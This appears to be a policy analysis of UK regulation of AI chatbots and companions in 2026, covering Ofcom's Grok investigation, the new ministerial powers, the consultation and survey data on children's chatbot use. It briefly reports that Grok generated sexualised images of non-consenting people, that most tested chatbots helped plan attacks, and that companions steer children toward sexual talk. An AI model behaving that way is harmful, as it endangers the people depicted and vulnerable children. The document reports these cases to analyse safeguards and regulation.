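On 5 January, Ofcom asked X what it was doing to protect UK users. X replied by the deadline, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. Ofcom received a separate response from xAI on 9 January. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X.

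Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists sections 9 to 12 and 20 to 22 of the Act, all in Part 3. These sections cover risk assessment, complaints and the protection of children, and require X to take proportionate steps to stop people encountering the worst illegal material, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

A provider must also update its risk assessment before significantly changing its service. Katten notes that Ofcom was therefore examining whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before introducing or modifying Grok. A finding on this point would matter to any social network planning to add a companion, because the duty applies before anyone has come to harm.

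X soon said that it had taken measures to address the problem. Ofcom continued its investigation and in February announced a behavioural audit in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert. For a chatbot, an audit can add a good deal to an information request, because the company can describe its safeguards but only trying a range of prompts can show whether they work. Reuters reported that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

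Ofcom gave its latest position in an update on 14 October 2026 that covered two matters. One was the commitments X had made in May on hate and terrorist content, which did not concern Grok. X's first quarterly report showed that it had met its targets for reviewing users' reports more quickly, but Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled such content.

Ofcom narrowed the other investigation, which concerned Grok. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, though only under specific conditions. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X corrected it at once, and Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about children's risk assessments, child safety and complaints about content harmful to children. It made no findings on those parts and may return to them if new information emerges.

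Ofcom is still investigating whether X has complied with its duties over illegal content, including complaints about it. In October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not yet decided whether there were grounds for a provisional notice. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

A decision against X could also settle whether images posted by the Grok account itself count as user-generated content. The answer would affect companion characters that reply publicly on social networks.

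### The standalone Grok service

On 3 February 2026 Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could investigate the use of the same model on X because X is a user-to-user service, where users can see each other's images.

Suppose someone gives Grok a photograph of a colleague and asks for a sexual version. If Grok posts the result on X, other users can see it, and X has duties to assess that risk, take steps to prevent people from encountering the image and remove it swiftly. If the person makes the same request in the standalone service, and Grok neither searches the web nor shares the result with other users, Part 3 does not apply. If the person later posts the image on X, X has duties over the post, but xAI still has none under Part 3 for generating the image.

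Part 5 applies to the private image only if it is pornographic. It then requires xAI to check the user's age, which does not help the colleague. Some of these images may not be pornographic under the Act's definition, because the criminal law on intimate images also covers pictures of people in their underwear.

It was already a crime to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. On 6 February 2026, three days after Ofcom's statement, it also became a crime to create such an image or ask for one. The new offence applies to the person who makes or requests the image. It did not make a private image count as user-generated content, so Ofcom's powers over the standalone service did not change until the legislation that followed the Grok reports.

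In its February statement, Ofcom left open the possibility of investigating xAI on other grounds. It was still demanding answers from the company about the risks of Grok and considering an investigation into age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, which runs to 14 October, lists no such investigation. Digital Policy Alert also summarises the February statement as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. That goes too far, because Ofcom had ruled out action over the creation of illegal images "in this case", and xAI could still have duties under Part 5.

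The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is looking at whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and whether Grok had adequate safeguards against harmful images made from such data. Data protection law reached further than the Act here because it applies whether or not users shared the images. It would also apply to a one-to-one companion that stores a user's confidences, but it governs the handling of personal data and would not cover everything a companion might say to a child.

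### How far the cases reach companions

The Joi investigation shows that Ofcom will use the Act against a companion service when it suspects that children can see pornography there. The provider can then introduce proper age checks or, like Itai Tech, block visitors from the UK. It can also remove the pornographic images and keep the companion. If the service is one-to-one and has no web search, the Act would then no longer apply to it.

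None of these cases tested what a chatbot may write to a child in private, so the question raised by the American boy's death in 2024, about private replies on a platform of user-made characters, remains unresolved in enforcement. The X investigation came closest, since the child safety duties also cover content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But Ofcom's published concerns about children on X were about pornography, and it has now put that part of the case aside.

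By mid-January 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into 94 sites and apps under the Act. It chooses its age-check cases partly by user numbers, which also limits the Act's reach in practice. Joi, with at least 100,000 monthly users in the UK, was large enough to attract attention. Many of the hundreds of smaller companion apps will probably escape it unless someone complains or a serious incident becomes public.

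The fines have so far been small compared with the £18 million the Act allows even for a company with little revenue. After the Undress.cc case, Ofcom fined the pornography company 8579 LLC £1.35 million over its age checks. In September Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. On 27 November it fined the provider of the Porntrex sites £285,000, according to Digital Policy Alert. Even the smallest of these fines could be a serious cost for a companion app with modest earnings.

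## February to September 2026: new powers and the government's plans for chatbots

On 16 February 2026, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to change the law. Less than two weeks earlier, Ofcom had said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. In the UK government's press release for Starmer's speech, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"*, ministers promised to make every chatbot provider comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content.

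The notes at the end of the press release described a more modest step. The government would amend the Crime and Policing Bill, already before Parliament, to give itself the power to require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. No provider would have a new duty until a minister used that power to make regulations. The government also wanted a power in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to act within months on a coming consultation about children's lives online. The consultation would examine restrictions on children's use of chatbots.

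Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity set up in memory of Molly Russell, called the announcement a welcome "downpayment" but also asked for a new Online Safety Act. Ministers did not offer one, but both bills became law on 29 April 2026.

### The power over illegal AI-generated content

The government's reason for the first power was that many one-to-one chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, as Ofcom had explained in December 2025. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI.

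Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a new section 216A to the Online Safety Act. It lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations, in order to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from:

- illegal AI-generated content;
- the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which are crimes that the Online Safety Act singles out, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse offences.

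The wording on priority offences matters for chatbots because a conversation can help someone commit a crime even if no single reply is illegal. During the Lords debates, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's online safety, described tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help plan attacks in the United States, including by identifying possible sites.

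Regulations under section 216A could give AI services the same illegal content duties as user-to-user and search services, or similar ones. A provider would then have to assess the risk that its chatbot produces illegal material, take steps to reduce that risk and let people complain. Some of the present duties cover only the most serious illegal content, but the regulations could cover all illegal AI-generated content. They could also require providers to report child sexual abuse material and pay Ofcom's fees, and give Ofcom powers to demand information, issue fines and write codes of practice. The regulations would cover a foreign service only if it had the same sort of link with the UK that a foreign social network needs now.

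The regulations could bring a one-to-one companion's private replies under the illegal content duties for the first time, even if the service had no search or sharing function. They may also amend any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot or an automated tool, so they could settle some of the uncertainty over whether a chatbot's output counts as user-generated content.

The power does not extend to lawful content that is harmful to children. Section 216A lists only the duties on illegal content, not the separate duties to assess and reduce risks to children, and the regulations cannot change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm. Encouraging suicide is a crime, so regulations could cover a chatbot that did so, though attributing intent to software is a problem. Telling a lonely 12-year-old that nobody else understands her would probably be lawful, so the regulations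 could not cover a chatbot that did that.

Parliament defined the power broadly. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, whatever proportion of its content comes from AI. That includes companion apps, image generators, supermarket help assistants and word processors with a writing tool. Section 216A does not define a chatbot or a companion, and it leaves the meaning of "AI-generated" to the regulations. Ministers may apply the rules to only some kinds of AI service or exempt some from particular duties, so they could cover every chatbot, as Starmer had promised, or only a few.

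The power has been in force since 29 April, but by itself it places no duty on any provider. In July the government was still saying it would close the loophole, so it had not yet used the power. Section 249 requires a progress report to Parliament by the end of 2026, unless ministers have put forward draft regulations by then.

### The chatbot offences that Parliament dropped

Kidron did not want to wait for regulations, so she proposed criminal offences for providers of unsafe chatbots. The Lords added the offences to the Crime and Policing Bill on 18 March against the government's wishes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*).

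The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a list of amendments dated 15 April, sets out the offences in full. It would have been a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced illegal content for users of any age. For users under 18, the offence would also have covered content harmful to children, chatbots likely to mislead a child into thinking they were human, and exploitative design that kept the child talking. Failing to assess these risks properly, or to manage them, would also have been an offence. The maximum sentence was five years in prison, and managers who consented to the offence could have been personally liable. A provider would have had a defence if it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and given users a way to report bad content.

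The amendments also defined a companion chatbot, which neither the Online Safety Act nor section 216A does. The definition covered chatbots designed to mimic human relationships or foster emotional engagement, "or which can be used in that way", so it would have included general assistants. Providers of companion chatbots would have had to assess risks such as addictive design, sycophancy and emotional manipulation, and set clear limits on emotional intimacy. People at risk of serious harm could have asked a court to order a provider to act.

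These provisions addressed the worries about companions much more directly than anything the government offered, but they had faults. One clause required the provider to ensure that a companion used language suggesting that the relationship should exclude others, when the drafters surely meant the opposite. Another made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produced content "detrimental to equality of treatment" for a child, which is vague for a crime with a prison sentence. Kidron had offered to work with both sides to improve the text.

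#### Kidron's objections to the government's power

In the March debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*), Kidron argued that the government had taken a very broad power without the substance to match. On scope, she complained that the power did not define a chatbot. Officials had told her they meant to narrow it later but could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

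Kidron also objected that the power covered only illegal harms, not a chatbot that coerced or manipulated a child. She spoke of Megan Garcia, who had come to Parliament on 5 March to talk about the death of her 14-year-old son Sewell, whose case helped to prompt Ofcom's 2024 letter. Kidron said families in that position had nowhere to go for help. Ofcom does not have to take up an individual family's complaint, and the police have nobody to pursue because they do not treat a chatbot as a person.

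Her criticism about enforcement was less fair. She said that the government's amendment did not cover it, but section 216A, as enacted, allows regulations to extend Ofcom's investigation powers and fines to AI services. She also told the Lords that the Online Safety Act had so far produced one fine of £55,000. That figure matches the total for Undress.cc but leaves out the £1 million fine on AVS. She was right that the power does not guarantee a remedy for an individual family.

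Her last objection, a constitutional one, was that one minister would be able to rewrite an Act that Parliament had spent years debating. The minister who replied in March asked for "breathing space" to consult, and reminded the Lords that they could reject the regulations. That is a real but limited check, because Parliament normally cannot amend regulations and has to accept or reject them as a whole.

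#### The government's answer

MPs rejected the Lords' proposed offences on 14 April. In the Commons debate (also on Parallel Parliament), the minister Sarah Jones said regulation was a more effective and proportionate way to deal with chatbots than criminal law. She said regulation would apply to companies abroad and would cover image generators and AI toys, which the Lords' offences would miss.

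Jones had a good point about image generators, since the Lords' definition covered only systems that mimic a human in some way. But a talking toy that runs on a language model would probably have met that definition. The argument about foreign companies was also weaker than it sounded, because the Lords' amendments would have let Ofcom ask a court for business disruption measures against an offending chatbot available in the UK.

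Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, pressed Jones on lawful harms. She called the government's approach too narrow because it focused on taking down illegal content, when addictive and manipulative design had been central to some children's deaths. She said nobody waits for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. Jones agreed that companies should design out such features but said the difficulty was how to require it. She offered the progress report that is now in section 249. The power still did not cover lawful harms, but the government was taking a power to protect children from them in the other bill.

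The Lords considered the matter again on 16 April. Kidron complained that she had met "process, not action", as Parallel Parliament records. Lord Hanson replied that the government shared her aim and disagreed only about what would work best. The peers voted by 121 to 115 against insisting on the offences, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). If four peers had changed sides, the offences would have gone back to the Commons. Every Conservative and Liberal Democrat who voted supported Kidron, and Labour peers cast 117 of the 121 votes on the other side.

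#### What the Act contains

Some published accounts of the Act get this outcome wrong. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's summary, lists a new criminal offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. The Lords' version of the bill contained such offences, but they were dropped on 16 April. Section 249 of the Act requires the progress report that MPs proposed in their place.

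UKTN's news report *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) makes a different mistake, stating that the Act requires chatbots to protect users from illegal content when it only allows a minister to impose that requirement. The confusion is understandable, since Jones herself told MPs that the power meant chatbots such as Grok "will have to" remove illegal intimate images. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* (2026) correctly describes a power that ministers are expected to use through secondary legislation.

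The Act does create other offences involving AI. One concerns AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Another covers making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", the legal name for nudification tools, as Wiggin notes. Neither offence covers offering a chatbot that harms a child through conversation.

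### The power to restrict children's access

Section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State make regulations requiring providers to prevent or restrict children's access to specified internet services or specified features of them. The purpose must be to protect children from a risk of harm, including harm from content. The regulations can set any age limit up to 18, and can set different limits for bans and lesser restrictions.

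The section gives examples of restrictions. Regulations could limit how long a child may use a service each day, or at what hours. They could restrict features that let strangers contact a child, appear to a child on live video or find out where the child is. The regulations could also allow Ofcom to enforce the rules with its existing powers.

Section 214A does not mention AI or chatbots, but it applies to "internet services", which do not need a search or sharing function. Even the most private companion app therefore falls within the power if the regulations specify it. The harm does not have to come from illegal content, so the power can deal with some of the lawful harms to children that section 216A leaves out.

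But section 214A is a power over access. It would suit a rule that bans children from using a certain kind of companion or switches off a companion's long-term memory for them. It is less suited to requiring a chatbot to respond well when a child mentions suicide. It also protects only children, not adults who become dependent on a companion.

The Act leaves almost every important term to the regulations, including which services, features and ages they cover. But the Secretary of State must use the power to make whatever provision he or she considers appropriate following the consultation that opened on 2 March, and must have regard to the responses. Ofcom must provide research or advice if the Secretary of State asks for it, and must publish the advice.

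Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, criticised an earlier draft of this power in *MPs give ministers powers to restrict entire Internet*. It warned that ministers would not have to demonstrate harm to children and could restrict content they disliked on ideological grounds. The enacted wording partly addresses this by requiring the regulations to have the purpose of protecting children from a risk of harm. It still sets no standard of evidence for that risk, so its effect will depend largely on how closely Parliament and the courts examine the first regulations. Ministers had made no regulations by July, when they said the first set would cover social media.

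### What the consultation found

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the consultation from 2 March to 26 May. It received 116,211 responses, more than a quarter of them campaign emails with a standard text. About 24,500 people and organisations completed the full questionnaire, and around 21,000 of those answered its main questions on chatbots. An AI tool called Consult sorted the written answers into themes, which officials checked.

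DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) warns that the respondents chose to take part and do not represent the public. Poorer families, for instance, were underrepresented. The figures show the opinions of people motivated to respond, and do not measure harm. They are still useful for comparing worries about different chatbot features, because the same people rated each one.

| Feature that respondents considered among the most risky for children | All respondents | Parents | Government's plan by July 2026 |
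|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading answers | 82% | 85% | Action on mental health advice only |
| Imitating a romantic relationship | 82% | 86% | Restrictions if the relationship is sexual |
| Imitating friendship | 80% | 86% | Mandatory breaks |
| Mature content, such as sexual role-play | 80% | 87% | Adults only |
| Realism | 74% | 81% | No specific restriction |
| Flattering language | 72% | 77% | No specific restriction |
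| Imitating empathy | 70% | 74% | No specific restriction |
| Encouraging more questions | 59% | 65% | Mandatory breaks |
| Remembering earlier conversations | 54% | 59% | No specific restriction |

Respondents were about as worried about children's friendships with chatbots as about sexual content. The government's firmest plans deal with sexual content, which is easier to define in law and which fewer people defend. It plans to address friendships by limiting uninterrupted use.

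About three quarters of those who answered wanted a minimum age for chatbots, restrictions on certain features, or both. Among parents, nine in ten did. Some respondents valued chatbots for homework and for explaining things to children with additional needs, while a similar share saw little or no benefit.

The organisations that wrote in separately were more specific. Companies and civil society groups suggested focusing on high-risk features, including simulated emotion, persistent memory, sexual or romantic role-play and anything that prolongs a conversation. Some groups wanted to ban companion chatbots for all under-18s, while others proposed a ban only for under-13s, with safeguards for older children.

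### June: sexualised chatbots

The government announced its first decisions on 15 June. Most attention went to its ban on social media companies offering their services to under-16s, but DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the progress statement published that month, also has a chapter on chatbots. It contains two decisions:

- Children under 18 will have no access to chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content.
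- Other chatbot services will stay open to children, but users will have to prove that they are over 18 before they can use features that enable sexually explicit interaction, including sexual role-play.

The evidence behind these decisions came mostly from charities and campaign groups. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material online, compared the way some companions steer children towards sexual conversation to established patterns of grooming. The children's charity NSPCC supplied an account from its helpline, Childline, of a 13-year-old girl who found that role-play "feels more real" than the more explicit things she had seen online. Childline changes details to protect children, so these may not be her exact words. One organisation reported that half of the 59 companion platforms it tested showed sexualised content on their landing pages without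 an age check.

If ministers carry out the plan, it will cover text-only erotic role-play, which Part 5 of the Online Safety Act excludes. DSIT's description of the problem expressly includes sexual content in text. A text-only one-to-one companion, which currently has no duties under the Act, would have to keep children out if it mainly offered sexual content.

#### What counts as a sexualised chatbot

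The June document is inconsistent about which services the ban covers. Its introduction refers to services that "primarily offer sexualised content", while its chapter on chatbots refers to services "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships". An app that writes erotic stories on request, without playing a character, would fit the first description but probably not the second.

Either version depends on deciding what a service is mainly for. If a company markets its companion as a friend but most of its paying customers use it for erotic role-play, the company could cite its marketing, and Ofcom could cite how customers use it. Part 5 of the Act avoids this dispute because its only test is whether there is pornography on the service.

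The rule for other chatbots has a similar problem. In her foreword Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, wrote of features "specifically designed" to enable sexually explicit interaction. A general assistant with an adult mode clearly has such a feature, but an assistant whose developer never intended it for sexual conversation may not, even if a determined teenager can get it to have one. The introduction is wider, covering features that "enable" such content whatever their design. On a platform with millions of user-made characters, that difference could decide whether the provider has to stop sexual role-play in every conversation with a child or only remove the characters built for it.

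The June decisions concern sexual relationships and sexual content, so they also may not cover romance without sex. A chatbot could call a 14-year-old its girlfriend and complain whenever she went out with friends, without writing anything explicit. Over 80% of respondents considered simulated romance one of the riskiest features. DSIT accepted that there was growing evidence of serious harm from emotionally manipulative design more generally, and said it was still examining which features created the greatest risks.

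### July: mandatory breaks and mental health advice

DSIT later published its full response to the consultation, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), which has the same main title as the June statement. The response repeated the June decisions and added that chatbots would have to introduce regular breaks for all users under 18.

The breaks are the government's main measure against emotional dependence. DSIT described attachment to chatbots as a "novel harm" and wanted to guard against it without stopping children from using AI to learn. In the children's consultation, 59% of respondents aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations, and 68% saw particular risks in chatbots that imitate friendship. DSIT will consult experts on how frequent and how long the breaks should be. The experts include a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner that advises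 the government on digital safety evidence.

Section 214A seems wide enough for such a rule, because it allows limits on how long children may use a service over a specified period. But breaks might not reduce dependence. A child could move to a different chatbot during the break, or wait for it to end and resume the friendship with the chatbot's memory of it intact. In DSIT trials with over 300 families, teenagers accepted a night-time curfew fairly readily and reported better sleep. However, those trials restricted social media, and a feed of videos is very different from a companion that a child believes cares about them.

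Breaks may also require more age checks than DSIT's June statement suggested when it said that general-purpose chatbots would not be "age gated". A provider can keep sexual features switched off until a user proves that they are an adult, without knowing anyone else's age. But to give breaks only to children, it has to find out which users are children or interrupt everyone who has not proved their age.

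The government promised to act with regulators against chatbots that give children harmful or unverified mental health advice. It did not decide how, but said it would consider all options, including banning children from certain chatbots if other safeguards were not enough. In the children's consultation, 18% of respondents aged 16 to 21 said that young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support.

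One regulator it named, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, can act against a chatbot that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. A companion that makes no such claim would probably fall outside that remit, even if a depressed teenager talks to it every night. The agency is reviewing how it regulates AI in healthcare.

DSIT also said that the Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, and requires them to act on content harmful to children. Ofcom broadly agrees about which services are covered, but the claim overstates the protection, because the duties apply only to replies that count as user-generated or search content, and much of a private conversation is neither.

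### Objections to the planned restrictions

Companies told the consultation that a broad legal definition of a chatbot would discourage innovation and testing. They wanted the rules to cover higher-risk services, not every product with a conversational tool. Some respondents said the rules could also harm games companies if they affected ordinary communication features within games. The July response partly addressed these concerns by exempting chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings", but left the detailed definitions to the regulations. Whoever writes them will find it difficult to classify a general assistant that is sold to offices but that teenagers also use at home.

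Other respondents doubted that age limits would work. Between 6% and 10% of those who commented on the likely effects said that children would get round the restrictions and might move to less safe services. Between 11% and 25% worried about privacy and the security of the data that age checks collect, including adults' data. Privacy is an especially serious concern with AI companions because proof of identity could be linked to a record of someone's most intimate conversations.

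The July response cites some evidence of evasion from other services. In research by Internet Matters, an online safety charity, 32% of children said they had bypassed an age check. Most methods were simple. The most common was giving a false date of birth, which 13% had done, and 9% had borrowed somebody else's account. The highly effective age checks that Ofcom already requires for pornography would stop children from using a false date of birth, but not always from borrowing an account. The government decided against age limits for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and asked Ofcom to research what else services could do.

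The finding about landing pages suggests that many small companion services currently make no effort to keep children away from sexual material. A new ban will not change that unless Ofcom finds those services and acts against them. Large companies are more likely to comply, so the ban could have its greatest effect on services that already have some safeguards.

Civil society groups made the more basic criticism that restricting access does not make a chatbot safer for the children still allowed to use it. As Dinenage and Kidron had done, they asked for a duty on providers to assess the risks of a chatbot's design and reduce them before children use it. The June and July plans include no such general duty for lawful harms. The criticism is strong for general assistants, which will remain open to children and which DSIT says are the chatbots they use most.

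### A new prime minister and a new department

After replacing Starmer as prime minister, Andy Burnham dismissed Kendall and abolished DSIT, which had written the July response days earlier, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). Privy Council (2026) records show that Lisa Nandy took office as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on 21 July. Online safety moved to her department and responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July.

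In *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, Howse and Figueiredo (2026) reported critics' warnings that legislation could stall as a result. Supporters thought the change might eventually produce a more coherent approach. The division is awkward for AI companions because Nandy's department has the online safety powers, the Cabinet Office leads on AI, and the planned work on mental health advice also involves the health department and its regulators.

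The change of government did not affect the powers. Both Acts give them to "the Secretary of State" and name no department, so Nandy could use them without a new law. The duty to act on the consultation and the deadline for a progress report on illegal AI-generated content also remained. But section 214A leaves the choice of restrictions to the minister, and neither Act requires Nandy to ban sexualised chatbots or make breaks mandatory.

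In her first major statement on the subject, *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* of 8 September, Nandy did not mention chatbots, so she neither confirmed nor withdrew the plans for them. She announced legislation to make large technology companies build protections against nude images into children's devices. This carried forward one part of her predecessors' programme. In June the government had given companies three months to improve protections on children's phones and had threatened to legislate if they did not, and Nandy judged their proposals inadequate. She also said that the government would require apps that children use to stop them seeing or sharing nudity, which might affect a companion that produces such pictures.

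## November 2026: what Ofcom found about chatbots and companions

Ofcom published its survey eleven weeks after Nandy's statement on protecting children online. Researchers surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age. Ofcom also surveyed adults in Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland. A Bengali-language report by the news site bdnews24 (2026) gives the adult sample size as 2,081.

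UK schools are on holiday for most of August, so some children may have used chatbots less for homework than usual and perhaps chatted to them more for fun. This may have affected answers about daily use, but it had little effect on answers about the previous six months.

### What children and adults reported

Ofcom found that 81% of children who use the internet had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. It said young people were leading the UK's adoption of chatbots. Counting only children who are online excludes few teenagers. *Beyond the headlines*, a June 2026 article by the government's chief scientific adviser, puts mobile phone ownership among UK 13- to 15-year-olds at 97%.

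Older adults probably account for much of the gap between children and adults. In an adult survey Ofcom published earlier in 2026, 79% of people aged 16 to 24 used AI tools, compared with 54% of all adults, according to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*. That survey asked about AI tools in general, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for chatbots, but they suggest that a 17-year-old and a 22-year-old are about equally likely to use a chatbot.

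Ofcom reported most of its detailed results as shares of the children who use chatbots. Multiplying these by 0.81 converts them to shares of all children online.

| What children reported | Share of child chatbot users | Share of all children online |
|---|---|---|
| Using a chatbot at least weekly | 82% | 66% |
| Asking questions or exploring interests | 54% | 44% |
| Schoolwork or homework | 53% | 43% |
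| Using a chatbot daily | 35% | 28% |
| Company or someone to talk to | 9% | 7% |

Children could give more than one reason, so the same child may appear in several rows. The 7% in the last row is about two children in a class of 30. The 9% is a share of users, not of all children, but news reports often leave out "of users".

bdnews24 reports that just over a third of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot, which included asking it to behave like a person and make decisions. This result does not support the site's headline that teenagers now rely on AI chatbots to make decisions (in translation). A teenager might ask a chatbot to play a ship's captain and choose the next port, but that decision applies only within the game.

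The role-play figure excludes younger children, so it is not directly comparable with the 9%. It suggests that many more teenagers role-play with chatbots than would describe them as company. Role-play is one of the main things companion services offer, and a count of children seeking company will miss much of it.

Among adults, 12% had talked to AI-generated characters and 8% had used chatbots for mental health purposes. The news report does not specify whether these are percentages of all adults or only of those who use chatbots. If only of users, they equal roughly 8% and 5% of all adults.

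### Eight to 17 or 11 to 17?

Published accounts differ on which ages the 81% covers. Children of the Digital Age and bdnews24 apply it to children aged 8 to 17. The telecoms news service Telecompaper, in *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, applies it to ages 11 to 17, but gives the 9% for users aged 8 to 17.

The wider range is more likely to be right. The sample began at age 8, Ofcom's headline refers to UK children without qualification, and Children of the Digital Age explicitly describes the group behind the figure as UK internet users aged 8 to 17. The conflict is still a reason to treat the exact figure with some caution.

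An error here would matter most for claims about younger children, who seem to use chatbots less. In Ireland, the charity CyberSafeKids found in September 2026 that 55% of surveyed primary pupils aged 8 to 12 used chatbots, compared with 76% of secondary pupils aged 12 to 15, according to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026).

Suppose that Telecompaper were right, that half of those aged 8 to 10 used chatbots, and that each year of age had the same number of children. About 72% of the whole group would then use chatbots. But the share of all online children who use them for company would fall only from 7.3% to about 6.5%, so that finding hardly depends on which account is correct.

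### How precise the figures are

The results of a survey of 2,004 children will differ somewhat from the results of asking every child. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people who answered. About 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within that margin of the true figure.

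The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way for the 81% and about 2.1 points for the adults' 64%. The 17-point difference has a margin of about 2.7 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. These margins are minimums, because weighting a sample to match the population usually widens them.

The sample included about 1,620 chatbot users, assuming that nearly all the children were online. The margin of error is 2.3 percentage points for the 35% who use chatbots daily and 1.4 points for the 9% who use them for company, so the true figure for company could easily be 8% or 10%.

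Only about 146 children in the sample gave company as a reason for using chatbots. An estimate of the share of these children who used chatbots every day could therefore be off by 8 percentage points in either direction. Describing them well would require a much larger survey, or one that deliberately recruited such children.

Sampling error is easier to calculate than the error in children's answers. A child may forget, guess or give the answer that seems acceptable. Children who talk to a chatbot because they are lonely may be reluctant to admit it, particularly if a parent is nearby. Others may not realise the question applies to them. *Children of the Digital Age* points out that a child who asks a chatbot for advice may not think of this as companionship.

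The survey can also overstate children's attachment to chatbots. A child who likes chatting to a fictional wizard may tick "company" without feeling any. The survey counts that child the same way as one who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night and has stopped seeing friends.

The answers also cannot show what the chatbots wrote or whether anyone came to harm. That would take records of both sides of the conversations and a measure of how the children were doing before and afterwards.

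### Comparisons with Ofcom's earlier surveys

Ofcom's new results can't be compared with its older ones to show a trend, because the questions have changed too much. In 2023, Ofcom's *Gen Z driving early adoption of Gen AI* reported that 79% of online teenagers aged 13 to 17 and 40% of children aged 7 to 12 used generative AI. Both the age groups and the question differ from those of 2026. The earlier question also covered image generators such as DALL-E, which are not chatbots.

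A children's survey that Ofcom published earlier in 2026 is a closer comparison because it covered ages 8 to 17. The technology news site DIGIT reports that 56% of these children used AI and 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Comparing these figures with November's would suggest that chatbot use had risen by 25 percentage points in months, while use for company had fallen from 11% to 7%.

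Neither change is likely to be real. The earlier survey asked whether children used AI, while the later one asked about chatbot use over six months. A child who tried ChatGPT once in April might reasonably answer no to the earlier question and yes to the later one. The words "as a friend" may also have prompted some children to include conversations they would not describe as company.

Adult figures on companionship have a similar problem. In Ofcom's adult survey, 12% of AI users, and 19% of those aged 25 to 34, used the tools for conversation. Carrigan, in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, objects that Ofcom equates conversation with companionship. This is fair, since someone may talk to a chatbot to practise Spanish or think through a work problem. Ofcom's November question to children is better because it mentions company directly, though it also includes having "someone to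 talk to", which could mean many things.

In Ofcom's interviews with adults, some participants treated AI as if it were a person, often without realising it. Ofcom describes people who asked for advice about a break-up or had a chatbot keep them company while they worked from home. These people were using general tools, which supports the view that people also use AI for companionship outside companion apps.

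### Other counts of children's companion use

Results from surveys by other organisations vary widely, mostly because researchers define companion use differently. Internet Matters, the online safety charity, surveyed 1,000 children and 2,000 parents in the UK for a July 2025 report. The charity's *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are* covers the main results, and its *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025) adds figures on children who have nobody else to talk to.

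The youth charity OnSide used the same words as Ofcom, "company or someone to talk to", in its 2025 survey, as Futurism's *Teens prefer AI over real person* reports. Particle.news' *Two in Five English Teens Use AI Chatbots for Advice or Company* gives the size of that survey. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked about companions and assistants separately and reports the results in *Talking to machines*. The Emotional AI Lab surveyed only teenagers who already used AI, and Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) summarises the findings.

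| Survey | Who took part | Use of AI or chatbots | Closest measure of companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, November 2026 | 2,004 children aged 8–17, UK | 81% | 9% of users, for company or someone to talk to |
| Internet Matters, 2025 | 1,000 children, UK | 64% | 35% of users, who felt it was like talking to a friend |
| OnSide, 2025 | 5,035 people aged 11–18, England | Not comparable | 12% of all respondents, for company |
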